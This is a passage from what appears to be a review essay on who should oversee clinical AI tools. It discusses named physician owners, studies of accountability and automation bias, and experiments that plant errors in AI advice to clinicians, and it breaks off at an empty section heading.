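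Nearly all of this is about clinicians who review AI output. Price's remedies strengthen the case for an owner of some kind. For now, he wants hospitals to give reviewing clinicians a clear, limited role and support them in it. Eventually, he wants developers to test tools with minimal clinician oversight and experts to audit random samples of output from tools in use. Someone in the hospital would have to arrange those audits and act on the results.

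A named physician owner would also see patterns in the tool's errors that a clinician reviewing individual alerts cannot. A nurse who gets five alerts a week from a tool that is wrong 4% of the time sees a wrong one about every five weeks. An owner who audits 300 randomly chosen alerts should find about 12 wrong ones, and would notice if eight of them were for patients on dialysis.

### How much speed is worth

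Suppose a faulty alert harms one dialysis patient a week. A committee that meets every 13 weeks will take 6.5 weeks on average to deal with the fault after someone finds it. An owner who can suspend the tool might take two days.

| Time to find the fault | Patients harmed, committee decides | Patients harmed, owner decides | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8.5 | 2.3 | 73% |
| 26 weeks | 32.5 | 26.3 | 19% |

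The owner saves the same six patients either way, but when a fault stays hidden for months, most of the harm happens before anyone has a decision to make, so monitoring matters more than quick decisions. The comparison also favors the owner by assuming that the committee has no emergency procedure and that the owner is right. The tool also needs a deputy to cover for the owner during holidays.

Many owners lack the power to act this quickly in any case. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of the nursing literature, distinguishes accountability from decision authority, meaning who may approve or interrupt a course of care. A hospital can easily make someone accountable without giving them that authority. The review notes that a required signature records a checkpoint but doesn't show that the signer had any real control. It found that none of the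 reports it covered empirically evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

### Who takes the blame

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (The BMJ, 2026) that relying on clinicians to check AI moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

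This doctor has examined the patient independently and doubted the output, which is all that advocates of clinician review could ask. The doubt creates more work and legal risk for the doctor, but neither for the developer at that moment. Toro-Tobon and colleagues say that this arrangement makes clinicians the "final guarantors" of a system's safety, on the fragile assumption that they can reliably correct complex software while caring for patients.

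Developers have reasons to like this arrangement. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, note that a tool positioned as support for clinicians is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than one positioned as diagnostic. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* calls the clinician check a "crutch" that lets manufacturers move risk out of their products and onto users. Hardian is a consultancy with a stake in the subject, but its complaint is close to the one made in the BMJ.

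A named physician can become a *moral crumple zone*, Elish's term in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they barely control. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps that the automatic system had started. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a headline.

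The operators did make a mistake, the equivalent of a wrongful override in clinical AI, and it turned a minor incident into a major one. But they got most of the blame even though the clogged pipe behind the accident had been causing trouble for weeks and the managers, who had the power to shut the reactor down, had chosen not to.

Elish also discusses an exception, in which the press blamed the computer. A software error caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The harm came to light slowly, so investigators had already faulted the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it. The machine's operators also had no way of knowing about the malfunction unless patients told them they were in pain.

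A named clinical owner could less easily use that excuse, because it is the owner's job to know. Whether it is fair to blame the owner depends on what the hospital provided. An owner who sees the fault on a dashboard and can suspend the tool but leaves it running is like the managers at Three Mile Island, while one who gets no data and needs three signatures to stop anything is more like the operators.

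Elish writes about public blame, and "liability sink" is the term for its legal counterpart. Lawton and colleagues describe a tool that recommends starting insulin. The doctor may not know that the tool is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and the recommendation may make the doctor doubt their own judgement. Under English guidance, the doctor still makes the final decision and may bear the legal consequences. Lawton heads clinical AI at an NHS trust in Bradford, and his declaration of interests lists him as "a potential liability sink".

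Unfair blame can also make care less safe. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in a serious error often suffer depression, anxiety or worse, and that learning from the error helps them cope. If nobody can explain why the tool was wrong, clinicians can learn little from the error except not to use the tool. Christopher Myers, a management researcher, told Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that assistive AI risks imposing an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians. In Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025), he compares expecting doctors to understand and apply AI perfectly on their own to expecting pilots to design a plane while flying it.

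One reply is to change what the tool shows. Lawton and colleagues suggest that the diabetes tool could predict blood test results or heart attack risk under each treatment, without recommending one. The doctor and patient would then make a decision they understood, and the doctor could more reasonably answer for it. Another reply is that these critics have shown what is wrong with accountability without control, and a hospital can give control to the physician it names as owner.

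### Four conditions for effective oversight

In a 2026 commentary that Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that human judgement protects patients only when the person understands the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge its recommendations and can intervene in practice. They want hospitals to build in these conditions from the purchase of a tool to its retirement, instead of relying on individuals to stay vigilant.

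Authority and practical ability are easy to confuse. Hospital policy may give an owner the authority to suspend the sepsis alert, but they can do so in practice only if someone in IT will switch it off on a Sunday and the ward has another way to screen for sepsis. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* adds that clinicians must be able to reverse the consequences of an AI-mediated decision, so somebody should also find the patients already receiving fluids because of the alert.

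One hospital might name an emergency consultant as an alert's owner but leave her with a full clinical schedule, while another might give the same consultant half a day a week for the job and let her suspend the alert for 72 hours before the committee reviews her decision.

| Condition | Title, no protected time | Protected time and power to suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows sepsis well, has not read the tool's test results | Knows its test results, current version and weak spots |
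| Time | Opens the monitoring report when a shift is quiet | Audits a sample of alerts every month |
| Authority | Can raise concerns with the committee | Can suspend first and explain afterwards |
| Ability to intervene | Does not know who could switch the alert off | Has an IT contact and a substitute screening process |

Naming a consultant as an alert's owner probably makes the tool no safer if she has neither the time to audit it nor the power to suspend it. It could make the tool less safe if the committee stops monitoring the alert because it now has an owner. Giving her the power to suspend the alert would not help much by itself, because without time to audit she would be acting on the most recent complaint. Audits and surveys of owners' time could show how common this situation is.

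The second consultant meets all four conditions. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends that overseers have the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate a system, and she has roughly that. She would probably prevent some harm. But *From model failure to system harm*, which cites the same four conditions, treats it as an open question whether putting governance structures into practice reduces safety events and patient harm.

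### Does the owner have to be a physician?

A medical degree is not one of the four conditions. Physicians most reliably bring authority, because hospital rules already give it to them. Beebe needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis alert, and a nurse who owned that alert might have to ask permission to suspend it. A hospital can change that rule, and England's standards already allow a nurse to be the clinical safety officer.

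Which professional has the most relevant knowledge depends on the tool. A senior nurse may know the sepsis alert better than any consultant, because nurses receive the flags and start the fluids, which is the step where dialysis patients could be harmed. A pharmacist would be a good owner for software that recommends doses or checks for drug interactions, but would know less about a tool that reads scans. A clinical informatician, who specialises in health data and software, is the most likely to notice that an update has changed the tool's behaviour and to know how to switch it off. But an informatician without clinical training might not question a protocol that gives fluids to someone whose kidneys have failed.

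*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that reads prostate scans, says that overseers must understand both the AI system and the clinical workflow. Few people have both kinds of knowledge. Duke combines them by pairing a clinical owner with a model owner, which looks like a better choice for most tools than a physician alone.

Having two owners diffuses responsibility again, since each can assume the other is watching. The hospital can limit this by having the model owner check accuracy and versions and the clinical owner check what happens to patients after a flag. It could also let either owner suspend the tool but require both to agree before it restarts. That rule would sometimes keep a good tool switched off longer than necessary, which matters more for a sepsis alert than for software that drafts letters.

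## Experiments that make people answerable for using automation

A physician who expects to explain a decision might check a tool's output more carefully. Several researchers have tested this by holding some people accountable for decisions they made with automated help and comparing them with people who were not held accountable. Participants did the job of a reviewing clinician or an equivalent task, such as flying a simulated plane or shortlisting job applicants. None of them was in charge of a tool for months and answerable for its faults, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about named physician owners.

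### Simulated flights

Much of this research began in aviation. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes the kind of simulator task her group used. A student steers with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. An automated monitor announces most of the events that need a response, but it misses a few and occasionally recommends an action that the gauges show to be wrong. The students know that the gauges are always right and that the monitor is not. They can therefore make omission errors, by missing events the monitor fails to announce, and commission errors, by following its wrong recommendations.

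Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) varied what students in a flight simulation were accountable for. According to *Check the box!*, a later paper on hiring software, students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automated advice more and made better decisions. In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) writes that the same experiment showed that accountability reduces both omission and commission errors.

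This is the clearest result in favour of accountability, but it may not apply on a hospital ward. The students were accountable for accuracy, whereas a hospital could hold a nurse accountable for how quickly she acts on a sepsis alert, which would give her a reason to check less. A nurse on a night shift also rarely has her supervisor beside her, while in the earlier experiments, as Wilkins points out, a researcher posed as an authority figure and stayed for the session.

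Unlike with the students, imposing accountability on professional pilots of highly automated aircraft made no significant difference to their performance in simulated flights. But when the researchers looked back over the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

The second finding is a correlation, because the researchers could impose accountability on a pilot but could not assign the feeling of accountability. A careful pilot may both feel accountable and double-check, whatever anyone tells him, so the feeling may identify safer pilots without making them safer. Suppose ten careful pilots feel accountable and make one error each, while ten less careful pilots do not feel accountable and make three each. If their airline then tells all twenty that they are accountable, their error counts may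 not change.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, report that people in two samples who saw themselves as accountable showed less automation bias. Unless the experimenters caused that perception, those people may have differed from the others in ways that explain the result.

The pilots' results suggest that which doctor a hospital picks as owner may matter more than what it tells that doctor. A doctor who volunteers to own a sepsis alert because its errors bother her may do the job well, but her success would not show that a colleague assigned to the role would do the same.

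Skitka's group also tested shared responsibility. In one experiment, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with both members of each pair told to monitor the system. Crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six opportunities for each, and adding a second person did not significantly change either number. The omission rate was about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six, so the pairs did much worse than two independent checkers should.

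This fits the argument that sharing a job makes each person less careful. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A busy co-pilot could have missed events without feeling any less responsible.

### Telling people about their duty or about the errors

The pairs experiment also compared different instructions about checking the monitor against the gauges. Skitka told some students that they could check and others that they must. A third group was told that they must check and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could check. Students told that they must check, but not taught about the errors, made 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. None of the instructions reduced omission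 errors.

*Check the box!* found something similar with hiring software. In the study, 93 people, most of them psychology students, played human resources staff. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

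The control group of 28 got basic instructions. Another 33 people also learned how the software worked and that similar systems make errors. The remaining 32 read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. (The researchers never asked those questions.)

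| Instructions | Detailed pages opened, first job | Right applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | Right applicants chosen, second job (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

People who had read about errors opened significantly more detailed pages than the control group. Those who had read about their responsibility did not, and their choices were no better than the control group's. The warning about errors did not significantly improve choices either, perhaps because the control group already picked more than four of the five correct options on average. With only about 30 people per group, a modest benefit would also often go undetected.

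To test whether the responsibility instruction had worked, the researchers asked all participants to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law. The responsibility group averaged 3.50 and the control group 2.64, a significant difference. So people reported that responsibility had made them check, but their recorded clicks showed no significant increase in checking. The pilots' accounts were also unreliable, since they tended to "remember" expected cues that were not there. A hospital that asks clinicians to sign a statement that they reviewed an AI output would learn little about whether they did.

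Two smaller experiments support accountability more strongly. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates use an automated aid to pick out targets in a simulated combat task. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. Four equal groups would have had only 13 students each, so the estimate is rough. The less reliable aid was also wrong 40% of the time, which gave students plenty of practice at doubting it. A clinical tool that is wrong 4% of the time would give people much less practice, so accountability might do less to keep them alert for its errors.

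Wilkins tested whether accountability works with no authority figure present. Forty people played a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both the players' and the partner's scores. They did not differ significantly in workload or in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was Wilkins's measure of accountability.

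Wilkins calls these results inconclusive. The comparison also changed two things, because one group expected an interview and the other thought it was unobserved. Knowing that someone was recording the game may have been enough to change how people played.

### Physicians told who is responsible

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) studied the question in medicine. They recruited 105 licensed hospital physicians through a Chinese online research platform and randomly assigned them to four groups. Nine failed attention checks, which left 96 for the analysis, 24 in each group. They describe using simple randomisation, which would leave four equal groups only about once in a thousand tries, so the platform may have been filling quotas.

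Each physician diagnosed ten written cases from the question bank of China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, the physician gave a first diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician went on to the next case. If they differed, the physician kept or revised the first diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

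The groups differed in what they read about responsibility. Before starting, physicians in three of the groups saw a statement dividing responsibility between them and the AI's developers, and a prompt during each case reinforced it:

- *Full responsibility* put the whole burden on the physician.
- *Equal responsibility* split it evenly between the physician and the developers.
- *Dynamic responsibility* used cues about accountability that appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

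The control group had no such intervention. The results were:

| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The full-responsibility condition is the closest to what hospitals usually tell clinicians. Accuracy in that group was 0.4 percentage points higher than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9 points lower to 9.8 points higher. The trial therefore cannot rule out a benefit or a harm in nearly one case in ten.

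Physicians in the dynamic group had diagnostic accuracy 12.5 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Accuracy in the equal group was 9.6 points lower than in the control group, but the interval ran from 19.9 points lower to 0.7 points higher, so chance could explain the difference. The equal group's confidence was also a significantly worse guide to their accuracy. Liu and Wu suggest that splitting responsibility evenly may have led physicians to leave some of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

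The trial's other main outcome was *confidence calibration*, which is how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. Liu and Wu converted confidence to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured its distance from accuracy, scored as 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. If they did this case by case, the dynamic group's score of 0.040 is hard to believe, because few doctors would submit final diagnoses with as little confidence as that score requires. Physicians in that group got 28.3% of their cases wrong. Even if they had complete confidence in every correct diagnosis, their average confidence in the wrong ones would have to be about 0.14, which is less than 2 on the original seven-point scale.

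The score more likely compares each physician's average confidence with their overall accuracy. If so, a physician who is 70% confident in every diagnosis and right 70% of the time would score perfectly without knowing which diagnoses are wrong. That kind of calibration would not help a reviewing clinician decide which output to override.

The accuracy results leave a similar gap. Liu and Wu do not separate the cases where GPT-5.2 was right from those where it was wrong, so the results don't show how often physicians caught its errors. If GPT-5.2 was right in nine of the ten cases, a physician who accepted all its suggestions would score 90%, well above any group's average, without catching its one error. Physicians in the dynamic group agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so part of their gain could have come from accepting good advice.

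Part of it may also have come from better judgement about when to change. The equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and first diagnoses were about equally accurate in all four groups. Since the two groups finished 22 points apart, they must have differed in which diagnoses they changed or what they changed them to. A cue at the moment of disagreement could plausibly make a doctor look at the case again. It would not help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, because the cue appears only when they disagree.

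A hospital should be cautious about copying the dynamic design. The physicians knew what they had been told about responsibility, and no patient could be hurt or sue. The dynamic prompt differed from the others in both its timing and its message about responsibility, so a plain reminder to look again might have worked equally well. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue could gradually weaken the effect. They preregistered their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical trial registry only afterwards. The abstract gives two standard deviations for the control group's calibration, 0.105 and 0.145, but only the larger fits the reported statistical test.

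### Keeping the AI's result on file

Accountability can also push a clinician towards the tool's answer. Researchers tested this by telling six radiologists that an AI program's results would either stay in the patient's file or be deleted. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the others, they saw results they believed came from real AI programs, but the researchers had chosen every result and made 12 of them wrong. One radiologist did not fully believe the cover story and had not noticed the difference between keeping and deleting, so the analysis covers five.

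Eight of the wrong results called a normal X-ray abnormal, and four called an X-ray with lung cancer normal.

| Radiologists' errors on these X-rays | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded CT scan recommended | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Needed CT scan not recommended | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

The wrong results did far more harm than the record-keeping. Keeping the wrong results on file added 5.5 percentage points to the unneeded scans, which was statistically significant, and 6.3 points to the missed ones, which was not. Five radiologists each read eight normal X-rays per session, making 40 decisions, so 5.5 points is about two decisions. For the cancers, 6.3 points is about one decision in 20.

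Radiologists caught 19.5% of the AI's false alarms when its result would disappear from the file and 14% when it would stay. If the effect is real, making people more accountable does not always make them more accurate. Radiologists in every session expected colleagues to compare their performance, so they already had a reason to get the answers right. A permanent AI result also made them answerable for disagreeing with the software, because anyone who opened the file later could see that they had. The pressure could be stronger in practice, since these radiologists knew they were in a study and faced no lawsuit.

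Deleting AI results would be a poor remedy because a named clinical owner needs them to find out where the tool goes wrong. A hospital could keep the results for the owner's audits and tell reviewing clinicians that a reasoned disagreement will not count against them, but this would work only if the clinicians believed it.

### Process and outcome accountability

The experiments held people accountable for different things. *Process accountability* means answering for how a decision was reached, and *outcome accountability* means answering for whether it turned out to be right. A hospital uses process accountability if it asks whether a doctor examined the patient before accepting a sepsis alert, and outcome accountability if it asks whether the patient had sepsis.

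In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on decision-making under accountability, Sluga asks whether outcome or process accountability produces more accurate judgements. In the 2000 flight simulation, the students who did better had to answer for accuracy or overall performance, which is mostly outcome accountability. The people choosing job applicants expected questions about their reasoning, which is process accountability, and did no better than the control group. But the two experiments differed in too many other ways to settle the question.

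In a forecasting tournament that involved no automation, the organisers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability, a mixture or neither, and followed them for ten months. Forecasters who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for process shared knowledge more effectively, which made observers more accurate. The mixture produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

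Unlike forecasters, reviewing clinicians often don't find out whether they were right. A nurse who rejects a sepsis alert may go off shift before anyone knows whether the patient was infected, and treatment given in the meantime can hide the answer. A hospital that looks at outcomes only after harm will also judge clinicians on a misleading sample. Suppose a doctor overrides 50 alerts, 48 of them correctly, and one of the other two patients dies. Investigators who start with the death will find a wrong override and may never count the 48 correct ones. To hold this doctor fairly accountable for outcomes, the hospital would have to check a random sample of her decisions, including the uneventful ones.

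The audience matters as well. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know who the audience will be. Someone who knows what the boss thinks can just agree. In the Nevada hospital, Hart knew the charge nurse wanted the protocol followed, so answering to her gave him a reason to start the fluids.

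A mix of process and outcome accountability looks like the best fit for a named clinical owner. The owner can answer for process, such as auditing alerts and acting on complaints, and for outcomes, such as how many patients a fault reaches before someone stops it. The owner also has to pass on what they learn about a tool, and process accountability did well at this in the forecasting tournament. But the forecasters answered for their own predictions, while an owner answers for a tool that a vendor can change and hundreds of colleagues use. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long accountability's effects on people working with automation last.

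A large health system could test whether having a named owner makes AI tools safer. It might give 20 tools an owner with protected time and the power to suspend the tool, leave another 20 to the usual committee, and compare how many patients each fault affects over two years. Somebody independent of the owners would have to look for faults in all 40 tools. Otherwise the tools with diligent owners would seem to have the most faults, because those owners would find more of them.

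## Experiments that plant errors in AI advice

To measure a catch rate, researchers need AI outputs that they know are wrong, and a good tool produces few of them. Many researchers therefore use *planted errors*, which are wrong outputs that they insert on purpose. They take cases with known answers and prepare correct advice for some and wrong advice for others. Clinicians judge the cases with this advice available, and the researchers compare their accuracy with a control. Everyone in these experiments acted as a reviewing clinician, not as a named clinical owner.

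Planting errors greatly reduces the number of cases a study needs. Estimating the share of errors that clinicians catch to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 wrong outputs. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, clinicians have to judge 4,800 cases to encounter that many, but if researchers make 30% of the advice wrong, 320 cases are enough. The drawback is that clinicians in the experiment encounter errors far more often than they would at work.

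The measured harm from wrong advice also depends on the choice of control. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with correct advice, but by only 10 points compared with no advice. Researchers often report the larger figure, which readers can easily mistake for the harm done by introducing the tool.

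### Physicians trained to question AI

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

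Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps.

| Average score | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
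|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three, where the second group's top-diagnosis score would be about 62%. The registered marking scheme gave half marks for a reasonable diagnosis that was not the best one, so this score is not the percentage of errors the group caught.

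Some physicians may never have seen the planted errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest ignored it, the errors must have worsened the performance of those who consulted it by more than the averages suggest.

The trial is good evidence that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. No group worked without AI, so physicians using this faulty version of GPT-4o might still have done better than physicians with no AI. The trial was also small, with 44 participants instead of the planned 50, although the confidence intervals exclude zero by a wide margin. The team has since reused the design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1 to test a warning cue.

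### Whether it matters that the advice came from AI

Responding to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A textbook with errors on three pages might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. Qazi and colleagues cannot rule this out because they did not give anyone the same errors from a human source.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six cases and wrong for two. Human experts had written all of the advice, but half the doctors read that it came from an AI system and half from an experienced radiologist.

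Both groups of doctors were nearly 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the label made no significant difference. This supports the reply, though not conclusively. Among the doctors in internal and emergency medicine, the p-value for the label was 0.08, so the label may have had a small effect that the experiment could not confirm.

The reply is right about what to call the events in Pakistan, but that does not make clinician review any safer. If doctors follow bad advice from anyone, they will follow it from software too. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague only after they have looked at the case, and can then question the answer. An AI tool can show them its suggestion before they look at the case, and can do so for every patient. A faulty model also repeats the same mistake across the hospital, while colleagues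 tend to make different ones.

The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as often. A hospital whose doctors say they are very sceptical of a tool therefore shouldn't assume that they will reject its errors.

Gaube and colleagues also report wide variation between individuals. Some radiologists got both of the cases with wrong advice right, and about as many got both wrong. But two cases per person are too few to tell a sceptical doctor from a lucky one, as a comparison with coin tosses shows:

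| Cases with wrong advice diagnosed correctly | Radiologists | Two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27.5% | 25% |
| One | 44.2% | 50% |
| Both | 28.3% | 25% |

These results look much like what we would expect if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice. That may be why none of the traits the researchers measured predicted who would be misled. To pick its most sceptical doctors as reviewers or owners, a hospital would have to test each one on many more errors.

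By the same figures, the radiologists caught wrong advice about 50% of the time on average and the other doctors 38%, if every correct diagnosis after wrong advice counts as a catch.

### Experience with mammograms

Radiologists did worse in a later study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes this study as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They thought the category suggested on screen came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

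| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the tool's suggestions were good, so a department that checked only its overall results while the tool was working well would see little reason to prefer experienced readers. Experienced readers did better than the others when the tool was wrong, but were still right less than half the time.

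Skill does not always protect people in this way. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite an older study of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best, who had more correct judgements to lose. The two results are compatible, since Dratsch and colleagues measured accuracy after wrong advice and the older study measured the net effect of right and wrong marks.

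Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that, in an MIT study of AI advice on skin diseases, clinicians were more likely than non-experts to recognise the AI's mistakes. But clinicians can catch more errors than lay people and still miss many.

### Drafting replies to patients

An error in a drafted message can be harder to see than the wrong answers in the experiments on diagnosis, because most of the message is fine. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained a factual error or an omission that could harm the patient.

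Depending on the draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the error properly, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor "sent" at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. Since at least 13 doctors missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit doesn't show that the doctor checked the message against the patient's record.

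In pilots of AI-drafted replies in real clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. This may not mean that they reviewed the drafts more carefully than doctors did in the simulation. They could have been shortening the drafts or changing their tone, and a hospital that only counts edits can't tell those changes from corrections.

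### A classifier that seems to prove itself right

A doctor who uses a tool for months could learn from experience that it is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online. The physicians imagined treating 60 patients who had an invented disease with an unproven drug. An AI had classified half the patients as having high sensitivity to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

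The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| Drug | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Correct rating | Physicians' average rating |
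|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works equally well for all | High sensitivity | 89% | 50 | 69.5 |
| Works equally well for all | Low sensitivity | 56% | 50 | 51.0 |
| Useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 0 | 67.6 |
| Useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 0 | 47.2 |

The physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. In the first experiment, the average physician treated 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, and about 19 recovered. The average physician treated only 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, and about 14 recovered. The "high sensitivity" group did better, as the AI predicted, but only because more of its patients got the drug.

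The right comparison is between the treated patients in the two groups, but a single physician had too few of them for a clear answer. With 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates would often differ by 14 points or more by chance alone, so it is harsh to say that physicians in the first experiment ignored the evidence. Physicians in the second experiment had less excuse, because the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover anyway.

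A named clinical owner could do better than any of these physicians by pooling records. The 105 physicians in the first experiment treated more than 4,500 imaginary patients in total, and anyone who pooled their records would have found almost the same recovery rate under both labels. An owner at a hospital could make the same comparison with real records, but only by separating treated from untreated patients. An owner who monitored total recoveries under each label would make the same mistake as the physicians, and would have more data that seemed to support it.

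Vinas and colleagues urge caution about applying these results to practice. The participants reported their own profession, and they saw no history, examination or test results. The instructions did not say whether the AI had been validated, so the physicians could reasonably have assumed it had. Doctors outside research are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. As with Gaube's radiologists, opinions about AI did not predict behaviour well. In the first experiment, neither general attitudes to AI nor trust in this classifier significantly affected how often physicians gave the drug.

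### A pathology tool's own mistakes

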